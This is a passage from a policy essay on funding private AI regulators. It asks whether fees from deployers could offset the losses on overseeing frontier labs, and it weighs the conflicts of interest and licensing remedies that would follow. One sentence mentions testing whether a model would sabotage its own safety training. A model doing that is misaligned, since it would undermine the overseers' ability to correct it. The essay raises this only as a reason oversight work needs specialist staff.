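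The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* notes that proposals for outside assessment cover systems ranging from simple ones with well-defined uses to complex ones with many uses and harms. It warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people, and considers New York's law too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much. *Going pro?*, by Groves and colleagues, also calls for support for deployers and suggests that governments use purchasing to encourage it. But it recommends separate qualifications for different kinds of work, since a person who can assess AI in finance may not know how to assess it on social media.

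### Paying for lab oversight with deployers' fees

One organization could serve both labs and deployers and use its income from deployers to cover its losses on overseeing labs. In the earlier example, a regulator with three labs paying $8 million each lost $3 million a year. If each deployer paid $100,000, and $30,000 of that remained after costs, 100 deployers would make up the loss.

Those 100 deployers would also reduce each lab's share of the regulator's income from a third to a little under a quarter. The regulator would need nearly 300 deployers to bring that share below the 15 percent benchmark used in accounting. A successful firm could realistically reach a few hundred clients if the law required deployers to buy regulatory services, though New York's experience suggests that a vague requirement would not be enough.

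This assumes that the two kinds of work share most of their fixed costs, which seems unlikely. A specialist in hiring law can't test whether a model would sabotage its own safety training. If the regulator needed a separate $3 million team for deployers, fees from the first 100 deployers would cover only that team, and the regulator would need 200 to cover its loss on the labs as well.

Serving both groups could also weaken oversight of the labs. If deployers brought in the growth and profit, the regulator's managers would be tempted to assign their best people to deployers and treat the three labs as a prestigious sideline. The government could set minimum staffing for lab work as a condition of the license. It might have more trouble punishing the regulator, because closing the regulator would leave hundreds of deployers without one. However, the government could revoke only the license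 for labs.

The conflicts of interest would be harder to fix. Many of the deployers would be the labs' customers. If the regulator found a serious flaw in a lab's model, companies might have to withdraw products they had built on it. If a tenth of 300 deployers left in protest, the regulator would lose $3 million a year, on top of the $8 million it would lose if the lab also left. A lab could also recommend the regulator to its thousands of business customers, then quietly stop after a bad report. No government could easily tell that from an ordinary change in marketing.

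A government could bar a private regulator that oversees a model from serving companies that deploy it. But there are only a few leading models, and many companies use more than one, so the rule might exclude most of the clients whose fees were meant to fund the regulator's work.
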